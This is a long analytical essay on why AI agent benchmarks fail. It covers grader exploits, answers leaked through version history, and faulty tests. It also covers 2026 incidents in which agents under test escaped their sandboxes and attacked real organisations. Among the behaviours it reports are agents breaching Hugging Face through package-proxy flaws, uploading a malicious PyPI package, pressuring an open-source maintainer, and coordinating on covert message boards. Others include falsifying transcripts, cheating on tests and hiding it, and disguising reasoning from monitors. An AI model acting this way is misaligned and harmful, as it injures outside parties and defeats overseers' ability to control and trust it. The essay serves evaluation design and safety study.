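Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. Four of these would have flagged the main route on all ten benchmarks:

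- Does the grading code run outside the agent's container? (FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench and both versions of SWE-bench)
- Does the grader avoid running the agent's text as code? (AgentBench, NetArena and OSWorld)
- Are the answers absent from the files the agent can open? (WebArena)
- Can the agent reach only the internet addresses the task needs? (MLE-bench)

This matching favors the checklist, because the checklist was based on past failures, including SWE-bench's. A catch rate for the 219 flaws would also be circular, because BenchJack searched for the eight classes of flaw on which the checklist is based and was unlikely to find flaws of an unknown class.

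Work published before the audit is better evidence of what designers could have known. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist requires task validity, meaning that a task requires the skill it is meant to measure, and outcome validity, meaning that a pass indicates success. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhu, Jin and colleagues inspected existing benchmarks by hand and found that some overstated performance by up to 100 percent. SWE-bench Pro, SkillsBench and FrontierSWE appeared after the checklist, and BenchJack's exploits still passed 90 to 100 percent of their tasks.

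The charge of carelessness is partly fair for the widest flaws, at least in newer benchmarks, because a designer can answer the question about the agent's container in minutes, and overlooking it could invalidate every score the benchmark produces. The charge is less fair for flaws that remain after a designer has answered that question properly. The Terminal-Bench tasks with a separate grader had no flaw that the question would have caught, yet a strong attacker who read the grader still succeeded almost every time. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, a security checklist added little to a plain request to look for vulnerabilities, which is another reason not to expect too much from checklists.

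Changing the design also takes more work than answering the question. Zeng and colleagues automated the move to a separate grader, but they kept only 155 of 241 SETA tasks because the others failed a check with the reference solution or a trial by an honest solver. The dropped tasks may have been faulty already or may have broken in the conversion. Either way, a designer has to repair or replace them.

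### Answers in the version history

Benchmarks that use bugs from real projects as tasks are especially prone to leaking answers, because the projects have already fixed those bugs. Each fix is in the project's version history, a record of every change to the code. If the environment includes changes made after the bug report, the agent can look up the answer.

IQuest-Coder-V1 is a coding model whose developers claimed a score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers, or about 20 of the 81 points, by reading the repository's history and copying the official fix. SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to hide the later history and wrongly thought it was enough.

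An agent hardly needs to search for this exploit, because reading the history is a normal way to understand unfamiliar code. Even an agent that doesn't intend to cheat may come across the fix. In the earlier formula, this means the chance that a single run takes the route is high, so a short trial with someone reading the logs would probably have exposed it.

Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 report, published before IQuest-Coder's results, of agents searching SWE-bench's history for answers. The problem recurred after those results. *Preventing agent cheating*, a blog post by the company Superconductor, describes 12 runs in which agents on another benchmark searched GitHub for the original fix. The company then added a step that deletes later history before the agent starts and restricted web access.

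SWE-bench Pro had the same weakness. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, reports a study by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models. According to the blog, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix from the history or the web in 63 percent of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Closing both routes lowered its score from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Runs that retrieved the fix had contributed about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks by itself. The number of exploited runs was therefore a poor guide to how much the score overstated the model's ability.

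### Tests that reject correct work

A grader can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of them, or about 82. The audit's main finding was that tests reject correct solutions, but Wang and colleagues misreport it as finding tests that accept wrong ones.

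In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. One test required a function with a particular name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features the task didn't describe. For example, the original change to a mathematics library fixed three bugs, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested for all three.

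The audit covered only problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent does not apply to the whole set. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 16 percent of the benchmark would be faulty. This is better evidence for expected error than anything in BenchJack's results, because OpenAI took substantial precautions when it built the set in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove this kind of fault. The later reviewers had more time per problem and the advantage of knowing that a capable model kept failing.

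Unfair tests also reward cheating that needs no access to the grader. An agent that reproduces the original fix from its training data will use the names the tests expect and pass, even though one that solves the problem from the description will probably fail. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning included a reference to release notes that introduced a parameter the hidden tests required.

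Tightening a grader against exploits can create more tests that reject honest solutions. When Zeng and colleagues removed the checks that protected those solutions, their repairs stopped slightly more attacks, but Opus 5's honest success rate fell from 91.2 to 71.2 percent. With the checks in place, the rate had stayed within two percentage points of its original level.

Loose tests also remain common. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests from each task's stated requirements, confirms that the reference solution passes them, and runs them on work the benchmark has already accepted. On five coding benchmarks, 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4 percent) broke a requirement of the task. Three of the five benchmarks were designed specifically to avoid weak tests. The violations need not be deliberate exploits, since tests can also miss an agent's honest mistakes.

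In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which it called imperfect but less affected by memorized answers. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* objected. A late commenter who had audited the whole set judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable, for much the same reasons OpenAI had given for dropping Verified, and had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers without getting a reply.

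OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* eventually reported the company's own audit, which estimated that about 30 percent of Pro's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped Pro from its rankings because some models were copying fixes from the version history. The faults in Verified had survived three expert reviews per problem, so they are hard to blame on neglect. The recommendation of Pro is harder to defend, because OpenAI had just described this type of flaw in detail and one outsider was able to check all of Pro for it.

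## Why did agents reach real systems from supposedly closed tests in 2026?

In 2026, mistakes as ordinary as the grader flaws that spoil scores let agents break into computers belonging to organizations that had no part in the tests. The main cases came from cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer asks an agent to attack something to learn how much damage the agent could do.

Whether the designers were careless in a given case depends on whether people already knew about that class of flaw, whether a standard control existed that was easy to apply, whether it would have prevented the incident, and what danger would have remained. Most of the evidence comes from the organizations that made the mistakes, and they had reasons to describe them favorably.

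### An open connection nobody checked

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. All six runs used environments from Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers.

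Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to break into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic told the agent in its prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The earliest case dates from April, and neither company noticed until July.

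In four of the runs, the target was a company that Irregular had invented, but its name matched an active web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Because the network connection was open, Claude found a real company with the matching name, and its instructions implied that anything it could reach was part of the exercise. On a sealed network, the matching name would have been harmless and the statement that the test was offline would have been true. Perrow's theory describes accidents like this, in which small faults combine. Closing the connection would have prevented this one, even if nobody had foreseen the combination.

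Closing it would also have stopped the other two cases, which involved no matching name. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, as a trap for the simulated company. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so it was online. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the system clocks showed 2026. In the other, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application through well-known weaknesses, including SQL injection.

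Leaving a live internet connection on a supposedly isolated machine is a very familiar configuration mistake. Checking for it by trying to open an outside address from each machine takes minutes, much like running a grader on an empty answer. The check has to cover the machines an agent might break into as well as the one it starts on. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

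Anthropic found the incidents by searching transcripts for internet access, which was much quicker than reading them at random would have been. It started on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. They involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had only a 4 percent chance of seeing one of the six. The rate in the faulty environments may have been far higher, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs used them.

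Closing the connection would have been a stronger safeguard than writing a more accurate prompt. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone online if the prompt had spelled out which systems were in scope. But in all four runs against the real company, Opus 4.7 eventually concluded in its reasoning that the system was real and carried on anyway. The research model stopped once it reached that conclusion. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three uncontrolled cases.

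### One supplier, several laboratories

OpenAI and Meta also disclosed break-ins during tests run by Irregular. OpenAI's case closely resembled Anthropic's first one, according to a column in SC Media, a security trade publication. The model was told it was offline, and an invented name matched a real domain.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Irregular as saying that the disclosures "refer to the same underlying issue" and arose from "a single evaluation scenario". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not make several break-ins one incident. Anthropic's account describes three different fictional scenarios, which fits poorly with Irregular's claim of a single one. Irregular's customers may have shared a faulty network setup rather than a scenario.

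The formula for the chance of a flaw treats mistakes as independent, but what looks like one mistake by one supplier affected three laboratories. The disclosures are therefore evidence of roughly one design error, and weak evidence of how often evaluators make such errors. Any of the three laboratories could have found the error by testing the connection. The SC Media column proposes that suppliers keep a dated record of the network settings for every run, which would help customers trace the damage after somebody finds a fault but would not prevent it.

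Irregular attributed the matching name to "human oversight". It also said that the real domain was not widely known, and that people sometimes register a matching domain after a test has been created. Woodward pointed out that these are three different causes and that Irregular didn't say which one applied. An evaluator can guard against all three by looking up the domain and registering it. The lookup takes seconds and works as well for an obscure name as for a famous one, and registration, which costs a few dollars a year, keeps anyone else from taking the name later.

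Irregular has a better case on monitoring. Existing tools flag offensive behavior, which makes up nearly all of a hacking test, so they could raise many false alarms. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec replied that this seemed like a problem to solve before selling the service. In a sealed test, a monitor also doesn't need to classify the agent's behavior, because any traffic to an outside address is a fault.

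### Unknown flaws of familiar kinds

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. OpenAI ran it in containers with no direct internet access. The agents could install software through OpenAI's self-hosted copy of JFrog's Artifactory, a package proxy that fetches packages from the internet and passes them on. OpenAI's technical report describes four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory that agents exploited.

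| First use in OpenAI's account | What the proxy did wrong | Kind of mistake |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Fetched outside addresses on an agent's behalf | server-side request forgery |
| June 26 | Renewed an access token without properly checking its signature | missing signature check |
| July 9 | Stored outside content under the name of a trusted file | cache poisoning |
| July 13 | Unpacked data from an untrusted package before checking it | unsafe deserialization |

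Nobody at OpenAI or JFrog knew about these four zero-day flaws, but all of them belong to classes that security engineers had known for years. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes a standard list of the ten most serious web application risks, added unsafe deserialization to the list in 2017 and server-side request forgery in 2021. So the case fits step 1 of the argument.

OpenAI could have known the classes of bug and still not known where to look. The proxy's code is closed, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), so an outside customer could not simply review it. But the agents didn't need the code, so OpenAI could have had the same models test the proxy beforehand and report what they found. It has since begun using its models to test its research environments in this way.

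The easy control was to limit what a compromised proxy could do. GitLab's researchers point out that if a program can take over a destination on its permitted list, it can reach whatever that destination can reach. They recommend letting the proxy contact only the registries it serves and blocking the administrative functions that an ordinary download never uses. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then went through the proxy, which had its own connection.

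Limiting the proxy's connections would probably have closed the route to Hugging Face if a separate firewall had enforced the limit, because the agents gained administrator rights over the proxy. It would not have closed every route. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research project had used a different service, OpenAI's controlled web access, to create a Hugging Face repository with someone else's exposed credentials.

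Fixing the proxy one flaw at a time worked poorly. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed a login the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the requests agents could make. The rebuilt proxy came online early on July 6, and agents reached an outside website through it 47 hours later. The patched benchmarks in the BenchJack audit failed again in much the same way. After the break-in, OpenAI removed Artifactory from these containers.

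### What the agents were after

Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the proxy. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

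According to OpenAI's report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could already produce the right answer to any task. But from reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected the grader to check their transcripts as well and reject a flag they had obtained in an unintended way.

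As METR understands it, OpenAI had never turned on such a check, and the agents could have passed simply by submitting the flags. If that is right, the attack was pointless even as a way to cheat. METR's account is more detailed than OpenAI's and comes from outside the company, but OpenAI chose the period METR could study and could redact what METR published. The evidence for the motive is the agents' written reasoning, and METR had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to do much of the reading.

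Both reports trace the behavior to tasks with no solution. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Removing every unsolved task would be easy, but some of them may only be very hard, and very hard tasks are the most useful for measuring a model's maximum ability.

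The message board also let agents share discoveries, so their runs were not the independent searches that the earlier arithmetic assumed. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them. The next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers give out unrelated data. Perhaps one agent in thousands would have discovered this method alone, but after a second agent reproduced and posted it, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in.

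Giving each run its own login would have helped less than it seems, because the July board needed only the minimum permissions for installing packages, and METR understands that Artifactory isn't designed to stop its users from communicating. A separate proxy for each run would have kept the agents apart, but it would have meant running many more proxies.

### Six weeks of warnings

GitLab's account describes an escape that took about an hour, but OpenAI's technical report, published two weeks later, describes a much longer series of attempts. By May 26, 46 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face, agents had reached the internet through the proxy. Around that time, an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and activity on an earlier message board. On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym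 run in which agents were using the proxy as a message board and a stepping stone, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On July 5, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the proxy. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

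OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But responders didn't need hindsight to see the problem, since by June 27 they had already identified the improvised message board and the misuse of the proxy. It is hard to argue that prevention was too burdensome here, because stopping one evaluation would have delayed OpenAI somewhat, while continuing risked letting agents with a foothold in the proxy attack someone outside.

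OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which AI systems read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company expanded this monitoring after the incident, so it is partly judging the system on a case it already knew about. An alert is also not enough if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as happened in June. A more promising change is that staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

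Monitoring depends on records that agents can't alter. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use, but METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made the record show a false command or result. All the cases METR noticed were small trials, and it could not rule out that it had missed larger ones.

### Internet access by choice

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given agents internet access in its test so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of this cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July 2026.

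In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

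Open internet access that a task doesn't need is one of the eight flaw classes in the BenchJack audit. The agents needed to download tools, but not to write to strangers. AISI says it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. If it did so before July, that record supports a charge of carelessness. A list of approved sites would probably have blocked the file-transfer service and the anonymity network that the agent used. It might not have blocked GitHub, where the agent submitted the malicious code, because GitHub is also a common source of tools. AISI would have had to allow downloads from GitHub while blocking posts to it.

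Unsolvable tasks explain only part of this case. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task seem unsolvable within the rules, but agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes, citing AISI's technical report, that the institute also had not told the agents which online actions were prohibited.

AISI announced three changes. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. A live monitor will be able to flag or block actions outside a test's scope, whereas in July general security monitoring raised the alarm about three days after the behavior began. AISI will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route, and design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. In an update on October 1, nine weeks after the alarm, AISI described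 the security changes it had already made and the work that remained.

### Neglect and what would have remained

AISI defends its permissive settings by saying that they had been common practice and that the risk had been acceptable with earlier models. Common practice is a limited excuse. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand ruled on two tugboats that had no working radios, missed the weather warnings, and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held the owners of these two liable, reasoning that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

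The point about earlier models is stronger. If weaker agents hardly ever misuse an open connection, the expected loss is small and leaving it open may be reasonable. Leaving it open becomes careless as the agents improve, even if the test stays the same. AISI admits that it did not revisit its judgment quickly enough. It also had a public warning, because its agents' actions began on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. That left little time to redesign the test but enough to suspend it.

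It is therefore fair to blame carelessness for the unchecked connection in Irregular's tests and for OpenAI's decision to keep going after June 27. Carelessness is a much less convincing explanation for the flaws in the proxy, because OpenAI did not write that software and its own attempt to repair the known problems lasted two days.

Better instructions would have reduced the danger without removing it. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Even a hundredfold drop would leave seven of 700 attackers, and on a shared message board one agent's discovery is available to all the others.

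The agents also did damage that no limit on the proxy's outside connections would have prevented. On July 19, some of them used a recently published Linux flaw to break out of a container on OpenAI's network and move through connected systems. A well-placed firewall might have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but they could still have gained administrator rights inside OpenAI's research infrastructure.

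## Is an AI agent under test an adversary in the security sense?

According to step 3 of the argument, the optimizer searches an evaluation environment and needs to find only one flaw. In software security, the one searching is usually a person who wants to break in and knows the owner would object. An AI agent under test may have no such intention, so lessons from security may not apply to it.

### The security mindset

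Designers of flawed tests seem to lack what security engineers call the security mindset, the habit of thinking about how to make things fail. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) contrasts this with the habit of good engineers, who think about how to make things work. Schneier's example is a toy ant farm that came without ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address so that the company could mail some. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote down.

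Schneier thinks this habit is far harder to teach than technical subjects such as cryptography. That helps the designers' defense a little, because a competent engineer can easily lack the habit, but a team that knows this can ask someone else to look for flaws. Emmett Shear, a programmer who also handled security at his own company, commented under the essay that he could not build things and look for ways to break them on the same day.

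*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a 2017 dialogue by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes ordinary paranoia from security mindset. People with ordinary paranoia imagine attacks and block each one. To protect a file of passwords, they might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may find a way to make it do so. Hiding seven keys adds little protection, because someone who can read the whole disk will probably find them all. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check logins but cannot turn back into the password. The passwords' safety then no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

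Several failed repairs in the BenchJack audit, such as the list of forbidden file names for SWE-bench Verified, were examples of ordinary paranoia. Moving the grader out of the agent's container is closer to hashing passwords, because the designer no longer has to assume that the agent won't tamper with the grader's files.

Yudkowsky borrows another example from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies sent automatic emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming that replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies, some containing bank statements. Irregular's tests failed in 2026 for much the same reason, when agents attacked a real company whose domain matched an invented name. A designer might have foreseen this by thinking hard about who could own the name, but following a rule against using any domain outside their control would also have prevented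 it. This weakens step 5 of the argument, because a simple rule can sometimes prevent a flaw that nobody foresaw.

The pseudonymous elspood, who has worked in computer security since 2000, draws similar lessons in *Security Mindset* (2022). One client had the same cross-site scripting flaw every year because its developers filtered out only the exact attack elspood had last reported and never fixed how the site displayed user input. Elspood writes that lists of known attacks are mostly backward-looking, though compiling them can eventually show people the general fix.

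General fixes, which make a whole class of mistake impossible, also have limits. Elspood found them for only about 80 percent of web vulnerabilities, and doubts that anyone can list even every category of failure. For the rest, someone has to imagine how the software could be misused. Elspood used to ask developers for three "abuser stories" for each new feature, such as a customer who tries to pay −$100 and get a refund. Most reviewers in the experiment by Braz and colleagues missed a bug involving a negative amount like this one. The designer of an evaluation environment could similarly ask for three ways an agent might pass each task without doing it.

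### Does the training process think back?

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that intuitions from security need not apply to training AI systems. He was writing about how to give AI systems good values, but his objection is also relevant to evaluation environments. In the discussion that followed, a critic suggested that security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system is "thinking back", and Pope replied that the mathematics of training does not think back.

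A defense that blocks 99 percent of new attacks on a computer system soon blocks almost none, because attackers switch to whatever still works. Pope's best argument is that a training method that produces good values 99 percent of the time will stay that reliable, because the training algorithm does not adapt to defeat it. He also said pretrained models, which learn from large amounts of text before developers train them on a particular task, had brought enormous progress against specification gaming. Such a model already has some idea of what people usually mean, so it is less likely to misinterpret an incomplete instruction.

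The critic agreed that training is neutral but pointed out that it is still a search for programs that score well, and that the program it finds may itself reason in response. Yudkowsky had already argued in his dialogue that optimization matters more than having an adversary. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of doing so, and random testing would almost certainly never find one. A process that selects for the misbehavior can find such an input without any hostile intent.

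Reinforcement learning selects in this way. Suppose an agent cheats in one attempt in 1,000 on a task it cannot solve honestly, and each round of training doubles the odds that it cheats. After ten rounds, it cheats about half the time. Pope's point about adaptation therefore doesn't help the designer of a flawed reward. If a patch stops 99 percent of cheating attempts, the other 1 percent still earn the reward, and training makes them more common.

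The evidence on pretrained models is also mixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning. The survey calls this result only suggestive because it covers one family of models. The result fits the view that pretraining gives a model a fairly good idea of what people want and rewards can then teach it to do something else.

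Pope conceded that if training produced a misaligned AI system, the system would be an adversary that reasons against its developers, and the security mindset would then be appropriate. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often training produces such a system.

### Blind search, score-seeking and knowing cheating

The word "optimizer" in step 3 covers searchers that behave quite differently. In blind search, a training algorithm tries variations and keeps whatever scores well, as when Popov's robot arm flipped the brick. The closest equivalent in security is a fuzzer. Blind search can find flaws that no designer imagined, so the arithmetic of many small errors applies to it. But the algorithm doesn't try to hide the exploit, which is usually visible in the highest-scoring runs, so the designers can watch those runs, repair the reward and train again.

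This defense can fail if the designers make the monitoring part of the reward. MIRI reports that when developers use a monitor of a model's written reasoning as a training signal, the model can learn to disguise its reasoning and keep cheating. The model doesn't need to plan this, because cheating that the monitor misses scores higher than cheating that it catches.

Unlike a blind search, a trained agent can read the files around it, guess how the grader works and try any route to a score, without considering what the designers wanted. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested three models on series of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in an environment where an agent could find the hidden solution. The models often needed several games to discover that they could do this, but once they had used the solution, they almost always did so again. A designer who stops testing after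 two or three games could easily miss the flaw.

This kind of agent explores a system much as an attacker does. But if it cheats only because nobody has told it which routes are off limits, clear instructions should solve most of the problem. A notice on the login page does little to stop a human attacker, who already knows the rules.

The security analogy fits best when an agent knows that a route is unwanted and takes it anyway. Instructions may have little effect on such an agent, and it may choose the exploit a monitor is least likely to notice. The designers also can't rely on its account of what it did, or on the same model to report every flaw it finds in a review. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their grader worked, seem to fit this case because they expected the grader to reject flags obtained in unintended ways.

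An agent's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what it knows. A more practical way to tell a score-seeking agent from one that knowingly cheats is to forbid cheating and measure how much the cheating rate falls.

### When developers ask agents not to cheat

According to *EvalSafetyGap*, METR's published cases of reward hacking involved agents that exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated the evaluation's timer. For its June 2025 report on reward hacking, METR gave agents a task with five different wordings and counted how often they cheated. The table below summarizes the results as MIRI reproduces them.

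| What the prompt added | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five figures are multiples of 5, so there may have been as few as 20 runs per wording. In that case, the gap between 80 and 70 percent would be only two runs, so the table is a poor guide to which wording works best. But none of the wordings prevented most of the cheating, which is evidence against the idea that the agents just needed to be told.

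An agent can read "do not cheat" and not regard its trick as cheating, so breaking the instruction doesn't prove that it knew it was cheating. MIRI cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and the models often described the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Other examples are stronger evidence that the model knew. In reasoning that OpenAI recorded during training, one model wrote "Let's hack" after planning to report success immediately whenever the input was empty.

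OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, tested more directly whose wishes a model follows. They trained OpenAI's o3 on claims about the preferences of its users and developers and those of the grader, then tested what it did when the two conflicted. According to MIRI, o3 strongly favored the grader, increasingly so as training went on. This suggests that a model can learn to seek high scores in training, rather than doing so only because it misunderstood a particular task.

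### Where this stands in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest recent case of a model that may have cheated knowingly. METR (2026) tested it before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task, according to MIRI, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* adds that the model tried to hide what it had done, which is hard to explain if it thought its methods were allowed.

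METR tried to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete with a 50% success rate. Its estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how it treated the cheating, and it considered none of them reliable. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, so the post is unlikely to overstate the problem. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, a safety report that developers publish with a model.

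In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) tested nine other models on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux. Gui blocked the network, removed all later changes from the version history and gave the agents read-only access to files, so the environment contained no answer to find. Nearly every model still looked for one. The agents typically tried to solve the problem first and began searching when they got stuck. They searched the version history, then the storage where deleted changes sometimes survive, and finally the whole disk.

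In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the project's stored data might still contain the fix. It searched for deleted changes, tried to reach the Linux project's website and looked for a second copy of the source code before giving up and writing its own plan. MiniMax M3.1 Flash looked for the answer on nine of the last ten tasks, while Kimi K2.7 did so on none, apart from some checks of installed software that Gui considers normal for the task.

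Most of this looks more like score-seeking than defiance. Gui describes no instruction against looking for the official fix, and a programmer with an ordinary bug might well check whether someone has already fixed it. Gui thinks the models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers. The study cannot confirm this because it did not compare models before and after training, but that would explain why the models searched so persistently where there was nothing to find.

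The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, did nothing that Gui counted as cheating, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Cursor's study casts doubt on this, because the same model retrieved the official fix in most of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. The results may differ partly because Gui doesn't count routine browsing of the full history as cheating. The fixes were also easy to find in Cursor's runs. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling rates from different tests and asks researchers to report how they decided what counts as an exploit and whether the behavior continues after they close the loophole.

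### Training agents not to exploit flaws

An AI developer can retrain the agent, which a browser maker can't do with the people who attack its software. If training made agents reliably honest, a flaw in a grader would matter much less, because the agents wouldn't exploit it.

The gaps between current models suggest that attempts to bypass graders can be greatly reduced. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming projects, includes an audit of 1,300 runs. GPT-5.5 submitted work with a clear attempt to bypass the grader in 26.0 percent of its 200 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 22.0 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5 percent, or one run in 200. The benchmark's defenses caught all 132 bypasses that the audit identified, so none earned any reward. The audit could have missed cheating that left no trace, and the gap between companies may have causes other than training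 against exploits.

Successive models from one developer make a somewhat better comparison. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for tasks that no honest solution can pass.

| Impossible tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
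| Computer use, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview, the newer model, cheated less than Opus 4.6 in every row and responded much better to instructions. On the computer-use tasks, telling Opus 4.6 not to hack did not reduce its cheating. But Mythos Preview still cheated on one in five impossible coding tasks after being told not to, and GPT-5.6 Sol shows that newer models do not always cheat less. MIRI also lists studies with conflicting results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

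Forbidding exploits during training has had limited success. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four models on coding tasks with prompts that described three exploits. Some prompts asked the model to use the exploits, and others prohibited them. The prohibitions delayed the cheating and made it less common, but all four models still learned to cheat. Under prompts that discouraged hacking, the models often hid or disguised the cheating in their written reasoning. In one case, the model recognized the exploits as reward hacks but presented its use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

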